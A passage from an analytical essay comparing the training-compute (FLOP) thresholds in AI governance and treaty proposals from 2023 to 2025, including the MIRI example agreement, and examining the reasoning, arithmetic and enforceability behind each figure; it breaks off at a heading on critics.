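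Miotti and Wasil's evidence on performance comes from GPT-4, which scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 88th on the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and the 99th on the verbal part of the SAT. These scores are a reason to worry about models trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more, but they provide little evidence about models trained with 10^24. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% on the same bar exam, according to OpenAI's technical report, so this evidence suggests that a cap anywhere between the two models' training compute would have prevented the performance that worried them.

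Miotti and Wasil also cited forecasts that AGI could arrive soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in August 2023 that human-level intelligence could emerge within two to three years, meaning in 2025 or 2026. If training compute had kept doubling every six months from GPT-4's level, the largest runs would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in August 2025 and about 5 × 10^27 a year later. Even a cap of 10^27 would have interrupted that trend, so the forecasts are a reason to act quickly but not a reason to choose 10^24 over much higher limits. A cautious drafter would want a margin below the trend, in case someone reached the same capability with less compute, but Miotti and Wasil did not say how large a margin they wanted.

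The remaining claim is that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society's list of company models above that level is short, which supports the claim, at least for large companies. Only two models on the list were above 10^25, though, so a higher cap would have interfered with even less development. The claim shows that a 10^24 cap would have had little effect on most developers, and gives a reason not to set the cap much lower.

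Miotti and Wasil described the cap as "around the size of ChatGPT". They didn't offer this as a justification, but it may reflect another motive. Perhaps they wanted to allow roughly what the public had already used for a year without disaster, and to stop anything much larger. The estimates fit this only loosely, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, probably took more than twice the compute the cap would have allowed. The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which narrows the gap. If one such operation equals two 16-bit ones, the cap allows about 2 × 10^24 operations in the format that large developers mostly used, but GPT-3.5 would probably still have exceeded it.

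Miotti and Wasil presented 10^24 as an appropriate starting point and left the final decision to MAGIC, so they may have felt no need to derive the number precisely.

### "Too low" and "too high"

In the same passage, they weighed the risks of setting the cap too low or too high, but reversed them. They wrote that if the threshold is "set too low, AGI could be developed outside MAGIC", and that if it is too high, some safe development would be delayed. In fact, a low cap delays harmless projects because it forbids more training, and a high cap permits dangerous ones. They repeated the first half of the mistake later in the passage, so it was not a single misplaced word. They may have been using "low" to mean less strict.

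The mistake does not change what the drafters recommended. They correctly said in the treaty that states would need to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. But someone who took the passage literally would conclude that raising the cap makes AGI less likely, and might then think 10^24 came from an argument against low numbers.

With the two words swapped, the passage contains Miotti and Wasil's best reason for going far below GPT-4. They thought that a cap that is too lenient could lead to human extinction, while one that is too strict would delay some useful work. If so, a drafter should accept a lot of unnecessary strictness. But this argument alone would always favour a lower cap, 10^23 over 10^24 and then 10^22 over 10^23. The claim about the vast majority of AI development limits how low the cap should go. Together, the two arguments suggest lowering the cap until it starts to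 hurt ordinary AI work. That is a reasonable method, but to get a number from it, Miotti and Wasil would have had to say how much ordinary work they were willing to forbid.

### An earlier limit of 10^24, and a dispute about GPT-4

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an online post from the spring of 2023, had already used 10^24, with a clearer derivation. The proposal was to let the largest training run grow by no more than 58% a year. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, and 10^0.2 is 1.58.) The limit for year y would be

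10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP,

which reaches 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. The author took the starting value from Epoch AI's chart of training runs, reading the level for 2022 as about 10^24. The author deliberately chose a date in the past, because a limit based on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who wanted a looser limit for delaying them.

The post put GPT-4 at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so under its proposed limit OpenAI could not have released the model until March 2029. A reader objected that the ceiling should be at the current level of AI, because otherwise everyone who had not already built a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and governments would be much less likely to adopt the limit. The author replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some countries already had the bomb and were allowed to keep it. The reader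 answered that those countries could threaten the others with embargo or invasion, but GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The author finally defended the proposal as a shared target, like the 2°C climate goal, rather than a policy.

The objection also applies to *Taking control*, which bans only new development. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 while its rivals could not train an equivalent. The treaty removes this inequality by banning the use of existing models too, but OpenAI and its customers would have to give up a product they already had. Miotti and Wasil did not discuss this choice, and *Taking control* does not cite the post.

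### What 10^24 triggers in Trager and colleagues

The same number appeared in August 2023 in a proposal to license frontier models rather than ban them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as international bodies audit countries' aviation safety. To keep its certificate, a country would have to require licenses for certain activities, including developing and deploying frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The paper gave 10^24 FLOP as an example of that amount.

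A developer training a model above that threshold would tell its national regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. Companies that met the conditions could train above 10^24. Countries that failed to enforce the rules would face trade sanctions. Certified countries could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones and withhold exports of advanced chips.

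Trager and colleagues gave no reason for 10^24 beyond wanting regulators to oversee all frontier systems, and they added in a footnote that regulators would have to adjust the figure as algorithms became more efficient. They did not link it to their example of licensing data centre operators with more than 1,000 high-end chips, but the two figures are roughly consistent. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a run of that size would generally need a facility large enough to require a licence.

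Lennart Heim co-wrote the proposal. Its licensing scheme fits reasonably well with the view he later took with Leonie Koessler, that compute should be used to identify models for closer study. Miotti and Wasil cited the proposal in their treaty as an early idea for an international organisation, so they may have seen the number there. But they used the number to forbid training, and they did not attribute it to anyone.

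### TAISC's two limits

Bilge's draft is the *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (TAISC). Miotti and Wasil wrote that their treaty incorporates some principles from TAISC and from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

Scholefield and colleagues report that TAISC would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. They give no reason for either number. They thank Bilge for his insights, which is some reassurance that they reported his figures correctly.

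Like TAISC, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, the open letter that Bilge's group organised, calls for a shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI Safety" modelled on the European physics centre, but it contains no figures that could explain TAISC's.

The upper limit is very close to GPT-4's estimated compute, falling between Epoch's figure and the 2.8 × 10^25 in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. A drafter who just wanted a round number would more likely have picked 10^25 or 10^26, so the factor of 2.5 suggests that Bilge started from an estimate for a particular model, and GPT-4 is the obvious candidate. If so, the limit expresses the March 2023 pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" in FLOP and applies it to the joint laboratory as well. This is an inference from the number and the date.

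The lower limit does not match a well-known model in the same way. GPT-3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allowed, so companies could no longer have trained a model of that size. Bilge may have wanted to bar companies from training anything close to a general-purpose language model, or may have chosen a power of ten safely below GPT-3.

TAISC's second limit partly answers the objection to MAGIC's exemption, because it caps the joint laboratory at 250 times the limit for companies. This helps only if one careful laboratory can safely build models of about GPT-4's size, which was a more plausible assumption in 2023 than safety at any size.

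### A misleading comparison

Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti and Wasil's proposal at 10^21 FLOP, below Bilge's at 10^23 and Trager and colleagues' at 10^24. The list shows where each proposal's rules begin, which for Miotti and Wasil is the treaty's Danger Threshold. The treaty's cap is a thousand times higher, at 10^24 FLOP, and Scholefield and colleagues give it separately in a later paragraph about proposals for an international laboratory.

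The table separates the three things that a threshold can do in these proposals.

| Proposal | Rules begin (FLOP) | Companies may not train above | Nobody may train above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24, licence required | no limit | no limit |
| Miotti and Wasil, *Taking control* | no figure | 10^24 | no limit for MAGIC |
| Miotti and Wasil, draft treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
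| TAISC | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Which proposal is strictest depends on the column. The draft treaty regulates the smallest models and is strictest on an international laboratory, while TAISC is strictest on companies. Trager and colleagues use the same 10^24 threshold as Miotti and Wasil, but would not forbid any training run because of its size.

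## Why did other proposals choose 10^25 or 10^27?

Later proposals mostly set higher thresholds than the 2023 treaty drafts did. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) used 10^25 FLOP to define "more powerful than GPT-4". A Brussels think tank adopted the EU's 10^25 and also cited the American threshold of 10^26 as a precedent. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, chose 10^27 because nobody had yet trained a system with that much compute. Aguirre would ban all training runs above his threshold, PauseAI would allow them if their safety were guaranteed, and the think tank mainly wanted governments to regulate models above its threshold as high-risk.

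### PauseAI's three tests

In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI asked for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters
- its training took more than 10^25 FLOP
- its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's

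PauseAI's definition is the clearest translation of the March 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" into numbers, but by public estimates GPT-4 itself meets the first two conditions, on training compute and parameter count. Epoch estimates its training compute at about twice the limit, and SemiAnalysis puts its parameter count above 1.8 trillion. A company that repeated OpenAI's 2022 training run would therefore be building a model that counts as more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI gave no separate reason for 10^25. It may have rounded the GPT-4 estimate down to a power of ten, or copied the EU threshold, which had entered into force two months earlier.

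PauseAI's parameter test adds little for models that use all their parameters on every token. Training such a model with a trillion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, the amount SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4, takes 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the 10^25 limit. The test matters for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses fewer than about 130 billion per token would stay under 10^25 FLOP on the same text, but the parameter test would still cover it. Scholefield and colleagues note that other writers, including Heim and Koessler, prefer compute to parameters because regulators can monitor compute more easily.

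PauseAI would also create an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve training runs above a much smaller size, which it suggests setting at one billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 3.3 trillion tokens, the amount in the European Commission's example, takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/500 of the main limit.

The next version (PauseAI, 2025), dated 4 February and copied on a mirror site, no longer named GPT-4. It asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The parameter and compute limits stayed the same, but the third condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4%, so the new condition is almost certainly GPT-4's result rounded down. PauseAI did not explain the change. By early 2025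 GPT-4 was no longer the strongest model, so naming it might have made the campaign sound dated.

An exam score is easier to check than "exceeds GPT-4", but a regulator would still have to predict it before training. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI conceded that capabilities are hard to predict and that a limit based on them may be hard to enforce. Scholefield and colleagues also note that small changes to the prompts can significantly change a model's test results. The same model could score 85.5% with one set of prompts and 86.5% with another, which would make it legal to train under only one of the two measurements.

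The February wording is also flawed because it presents the three conditions as PauseAI's definition of a "general" AI model. Taken literally, that definition would include a system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP only to read medical scans, although PauseAI adds that it does not mean to target such narrow systems.

### The legal figure at the Seoul summit

*Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged governments to recognise 10^25 FLOP as the criterion for high-risk AI models. The summit, the second global one on AI safety, took place in Seoul in May 2024. The proposed threshold was meant to classify models, not to ban training.

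The researchers did want to ban two things. The first was openly releasing a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, because anyone who obtains its parameters can cheaply put it to harmful use. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the 10^23 that the law professor Philipp Hacker had recommended for open releases. The second was developing "long-term planning agents", AI systems that can carry out complex strategies and form hidden goals of their own, until developers could fully control them. The researchers defined these agents by behaviour and gave no FLOP figure for them.

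The researchers wrote that their number built on the American order and the AI Act, which set reporting requirements at 10^26 and 10^25 respectively, and that a shared figure would give countries a consistent baseline. That explains why they considered these two numbers but not why they chose the lower one. In a note at the top of the document, they added that they chose 10^25 to represent the "unknown frontier", where nobody knows how capable or how safe the models are. That description was already a little out of date, because by Epoch's estimate GPT-4 was above the line, and the public had been using it for more than a year.

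In the opening note, the researchers also wanted governments to raise the threshold once models above it had come to be considered safe. In the recommendation, they wanted governments to lower it periodically as algorithms and hardware improved, although better hardware is no reason to lower a limit on operations. An agency could follow both instructions, but it would need a way to weigh evidence that large models are safe against improvements in algorithms.

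### Plans whose bans do not depend on a FLOP figure

Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who had worked on the two treaty drafts of 2023, wrote a new plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), with Dave Kasten and James Newport. Its first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would ban certain kinds of AI, such as systems that improve other AI and systems that can escape the environment their developers put them in, and would require licences for models above a certain size. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the four preferred training compute to parameter counts because compute is easier to monitor. Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body. He endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

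A FLOP limit alone would be a weak basis for a 20-year ban. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall to about a millionth of its original level by the end of the ban. A ban on AI that improves other AI would not weaken in this way, but inspectors would have to detect what a system does instead of counting its operations.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, gives figures in a separate brief for national governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief recommends requiring a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. Data centres would need a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100 chips. A data centre of that size would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so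 the data-centre licence would cover much smaller operators than the training licence. ControlAI gives no reason for either figure.

ControlAI's outright bans on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and on AI that improves other AI, also apply below these thresholds. If 10^25 turned out to be too high, the regulator could still order the deletion of a dangerous smaller model, as long as it found out about the model.

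Scholefield and colleagues recommended a compute threshold in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty but did not give a number. They thought AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were best placed to set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count the compute. Developers could train above it if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. An institute would test each model at intervals during development, and if it found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

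Scholefield and colleagues left the figure open because they considered both the right level and the right counting method to be unsolved research problems. Governments would still have to agree on a number before they could apply the treaty. The treaty also relies heavily on testing, although Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They want institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but require a pause only when an institute determines that it is unacceptable. They do not explain what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, which may be the usual result.

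### Aguirre's caps of 2025

Aguirre proposed two hard limits, 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind a model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a system runs. In a note to *How to not build AGI* in Keep the Future Human, he explains that he chose 10^27 because it was more compute than had been used to train any AI system so far. He adds that a larger or smaller number might make sense once researchers better understand how capability grows with compute. He gives no separate reason for 10^20, which matches the cluster threshold in President Biden's order.

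*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that, as of early 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If that was right, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP allowed at least ten times as much compute as any existing model had used. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run at that limit would cost about $700 million.

Below the cap, developers would have to register any run above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre also proposes strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems, so their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its model was small. Keep the Future Human sets the limit for this defence at least ten times below the caps, at 10^26 FLOP or less.

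Aguirre intends the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, which is consistent with setting it this high. He thinks governments should prohibit superintelligence but regulate AGI. For AGI, he calls compute "a somewhat blunt tool" and doubts that any limit would prevent dangerous AGI unless it were quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing instead. However, in a summary chart on the same page, he credits the caps with "avoiding full AGI", which his argument in the text does not support.

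A cluster running at the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the training limit of 10^27 FLOP in ten million seconds, or 116 days. Aguirre's reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio, and he notes that a cluster of about 1,000 H100s would take several months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### What Aguirre wrote in 2023

In the first version of his argument, Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, left the height of the cap open, as "N yottaFLOP". A yottaFLOP is 10^24 operations. He did say where danger might begin. GPT-4 had taken about 10 yottaFLOP, or 10^25 FLOP, and he thought this number "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability". (He also wrote the number out as "one hundred trillion trillion", which is 10^26, but his other figures show that he meant 10^25.)

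Aguirre's main evidence was that GPT-4 matched typical people on a wide range of intellectual tests, but he also offered a comparison with the brain. Rough estimates put the brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years comes to about 10^25 FLOP. Unlike Miotti and Wasil's earlier comparison of machines with brains, which specified no length of time, Aguirre's produces a total. However, the lower brain estimate gives 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has shown that a network needs as many operations as a person performs while growing up.

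Aguirre thought that a tenfold difference in training compute could be like the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. He wrote that systems somewhat beyond the 10–100 yottaFLOP range (10^25–10^26 FLOP) would be much better than existing ones, and that further scaling would soon lead into "terra incognita". From this reasoning, one would expect a cap near 10^25 or 10^26, but his 2025 cap is 100 times the number he had singled out.

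He did not explain the difference. By 2025, developers had trained many models above 10^25 FLOP, so a cap there would have outlawed existing products. Those models also had not become superhuman in all areas. Either fact could have led him to choose a higher number. A later revision of the 2023 essay already used 10^25 as a registration threshold, and he kept it in that role in 2025.

The higher cap would still have blocked some planned training runs. In 2023 Aguirre cited the head of the AI company Inflection, who expected to train models with 100 times GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate, that would be 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about twice the cap.

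The speed limit rose much more. In 2023, Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needed 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to keep up with human text processing, and he wanted a speed limit so that the most powerful systems would not dramatically outpace people. The 2025 limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is 10,000 times the top of that range. He had cited a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4 and put human thought at about seven tokens per second. With those figures, GPT-4 running at 10^20 FLOP/s could produce about 180,000 tokens per second, 25,000 times the human rate. A much larger model would run more slowly, but the limit no longer keeps models of GPT-4's size near human speed.

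### Objections and replies

| Proposal | Training line (FLOP) | Above the line | Reason given for the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | training only with a guarantee of safety | none beyond "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Centre for Future Generations | 10^25 | high-risk rules, no open release | US and EU rules, "unknown frontier" |
| ControlAI | 10^25 | licence | none |
| Scholefield and colleagues | left to safety institutes | audits, pause if risk is unacceptable | no number |
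| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | training forbidden | larger than any system then trained |

The best objection to a freeze at GPT-4 is that the threshold reflects the strongest public model when the Future of Life Institute wrote its letter, and nobody had shown that harm began above that model's training compute. By August 2024, Stanford researchers had counted eight models over 10^25 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. PauseAI's supporters can answer that a pause is meant to stop development before anyone finds the dangerous level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect failures that nobody has thought of. It also cites a forecast that leading labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028. That forecast supports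 stopping early, but it also implies that the first models above 10^25 were not yet critically dangerous.

A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. For example, if a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP produced a model as good as one that had taken 10^25, the panel could halve the threshold. They want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and they do not specify which tests to use.

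Borrowing a legal figure has a different weakness. The EU chose 10^25 to identify the most advanced models for extra duties, and the Commission may raise it to keep doing so. A threshold chosen for that purpose gives governments little guidance on where a prohibition should start, and if the Commission raised it, an international agreement at 10^25 would no longer match European law. Al Ramiah and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage of compute thresholds that they build on rules governments have already discussed. This is a good argument for the Centre for Future Generations' classification line, which would serve much the same purpose as in the AI Act. It is a weaker argument for the centre's ban on open release, which the AI Act does not impose at that threshold.

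The best argument against leaving room above current models comes from Aguirre himself, who warns in his notes that building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is deeply unsafe "is a dangerous road". A cap of 10^27 lets developers build first and decide afterwards with every model between the existing frontier and the cap. If one of those models turned out to be superhuman, the cap would have failed before anyone could lower it.

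His liability and licensing rules partly address this, because they would apply to dangerous systems below the cap, and a licence for the riskiest ones would require evidence of safety before development. But he acknowledges that regulation may not arrive in time. Until it does, liability would have to deter companies from training these systems.

Better algorithms make a fixed cap less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, by 2030 developers would need only about 10^25 FLOP to match a 2025 model trained at the cap. He writes that if this applied to the most capable AI systems, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". His plan allows an international agency to lower the limit, and he values the cap partly for the extra time it would provide.

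## Why did the 2025 MIRI agreement go back to 10^24?

Aguirre's cap was higher than the training compute of every model that existed at the time. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit many existing models exceed. Miotti and Wasil had proposed the same figure two years earlier, but the MIRI researchers do not mention those drafts when they explain the number. They reason that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, so the limit should stay below the scale of models that already exist and do not seem dangerous. They admit that even this limit would be a gamble.

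### What Article IV allows and forbids

Developers could train with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, their government would have to send the training code, the data and the expected FLOP to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. States would ban training above 10^24, though the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

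The MIRI agreement would keep existing models legal, unlike Miotti and Wasil's treaty. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies. The agreement therefore limits any further training of these models, which it treats as post-training and bans above 10^23 FLOP.

The researchers explain why they wanted a separate post-training limit but not why they chose 10^23. The limit is strict enough to stop a developer from repeating the post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1. If about 20% of R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP went to post-training, as Erben and colleagues report, that took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit. But Articles II and IV apply the limit to each run and do not specify whether runs on the same model are added together. If they are counted separately,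 a developer could post-train an open model ten times with just under 10^22 FLOP each time without needing approval.

The agreement presumes that unauthorised training beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. States could respond to it with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The computing for a run at the cap would cost only about a million dollars, which means many companies could afford to break it.

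The three numbers have stayed the same in every version, including an earlier draft, MIRI's May 2026 summary and the conference paper that MIRI published on 15 July 2026. The earlier draft, *Article IV* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, would have let a run go ahead if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. The November text requires the inspectors' written approval instead.

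### Why scaling laws don't supply a number

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning. The researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. A cap that is too low would waste a lot of value, and one that is too high would be very dangerous. But nobody knows how high is too high, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that can do AI research on its own.

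Companies use scaling laws to predict how good a large model will be from small experiments. But these laws predict loss, a measure of error that does not correspond to any particular ability, so predicting abilities would require a way to connect them to loss. One approach is to measure how hard it is to tell the model's text from a person's. Another is to match loss or compute to scores on standard tests, but this requires tests that resemble real work, which are notoriously hard to design.

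Scaling laws also hold only while training methods and data quality stay the same. In 2025 both were improving quickly, so a curve fitted to that year's models could not predict what a run of the same size would produce two years later. MIRI points out that the agreement would restrict research on better training methods, and that if progress really stopped, scaling laws might support solid predictions. Regulators would then have better grounds for choosing a threshold after the agreement took effect than before.

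Until then, the researchers write, "we would be taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. They describe a similar gamble on the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP. Some people would probably keep improving algorithms illegally. Inspectors could catch them using a new algorithm in a monitored run, because it would not be on the approved list. But nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the agreement relies on secret improvements not making runs that small dangerous.

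### From caution to 10^24

The researchers thought the best models of 2025 might be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI worries about automated AI research in particular because a ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce if many people had a system that could do the research.

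Given this uncertainty, the researchers compare the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and so should brake hard. This is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't show where to stop. Like Miotti and Wasil's similar argument, it would favour a lower cap than any cap proposed.

Existing models do suggest a stopping point. In its notes on Article IV, MIRI says that the performance of the best existing AI indicates how much computing appears safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. It gives three reference points, all near the frontier at the time:

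- DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24

MIRI's researchers judged that none of the 2025 models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, was yet dangerous in the sense that concerned them. They had better evidence than Miotti and Wasil had in 2023, when only a few models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. But the same evidence also supports higher caps, because by MIRI's count about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

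MIRI returned to the lower cap of 10^24 FLOP partly because it expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after it was written. The agreement cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the day the agreement started would produce about as capable a model as a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. The training compute of all three reference models falls within this range, so a developer training at the cap could build roughly another R1, but not something much better than the models people already had.

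The researchers did not publish this calculation, but they call the gap below existing models a buffer against algorithmic progress. The buffer may be too small. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement per year, which would use up a fivefold margin in seven months or less. Negotiators who accepted that estimate would need to start well below 10^24 to get the protection the researchers intended.

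Once the agreement is in force, its research ban is supposed to stop algorithms from improving, whereas other drafters planned to keep lowering their limits. MIRI warns that if the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models, and governments might be unable to monitor them. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

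If the ban were not fully effective, the agency would have to change the FLOP threshold. Its head could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Finding a hidden run

A higher cap is easier to enforce, because breaking it takes more chips or more time. MIRI compares a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips with a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips. The two runs take equally long, but the larger one needs a hundred times as many chips and far more electricity. In its notes on chip controls, MIRI expects that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

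The agreement would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The researchers then ask how long someone with the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach the cap:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 730 days.

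The figure of 9.9 × 10^14 is an H100's theoretical peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which no real training run reaches. But MIRI also gets two years from more realistic assumptions. It assumes that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and achieves half of that peak, so the two factors cancel out. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak, the run would take five years.

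| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 64 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 H100s, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months |

MIRI writes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected. The table shows that the post-training limit of 10^23 is weaker, because a legal, unmonitored cluster could break it in 73 days, starting from a strong model that anyone can download.

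A government that wanted to cheat would probably hide more than 16 chips. With 100 chips, it could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about four months, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take 32 years. The researchers concede that even the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

They nonetheless gave ease of monitoring little weight. They don't explain why, but the choice fits their view that setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low. If a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a superintelligence, catching every run above 10^26 would not prevent it. A low cap would still stop everyone who obeys the law or fears being caught, even if some people broke it in secret.

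The main drawback of a low cap is that it weakens trust between the United States and China. The lower the cap, the harder it is for either country to show that it isn't doing a forbidden training run. In its appendix on locating chips, MIRI warns that the agreement could collapse if the two countries suspected each other of secret development.

### Capping at the frontier or below it

The MIRI researchers mainly want to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. They hope that the danger starts somewhere above the best existing models, but they can't tell how far above, so they recommend staying below the frontier as a precaution. Other people might want a cap that prevents any model from being better than the existing ones. MIRI gives the example of someone who worries about job losses, for whom even a slightly better model could do harm. Both aims lead to similar caps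 in practice, but if researchers showed that somewhat stronger models were safe, only the MIRI researchers would have a reason to raise the cap.

Even a cap meant to hold AI at today's abilities would have to be well below the compute of today's largest training run, because training methods would improve before the ban began. If that run used 10^26 FLOP and methods became three times as efficient each year for two years, the cap would have to be a ninth as large, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

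The same calculation can lead to MIRI's number. Someone who considered 10^25 safe because about 30 models had passed it without catastrophe, and who expected threefold progress each year for two years, would divide by nine and get 1.1 × 10^24. The researchers don't present their choice this way, but the reasoning makes 10^24 look less extreme than it does next to the largest models of 2025.

MIRI cites arms-control treaties as precedents for setting limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. But those countries had to give up existing weapons, whereas MIRI's agreement lets everyone keep existing models and forbids new ones of the same size. This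 favours the companies that already have the best models, and a reader made the same complaint in 2023 about the 0.2 OOMs/year target.

### Critics of the number

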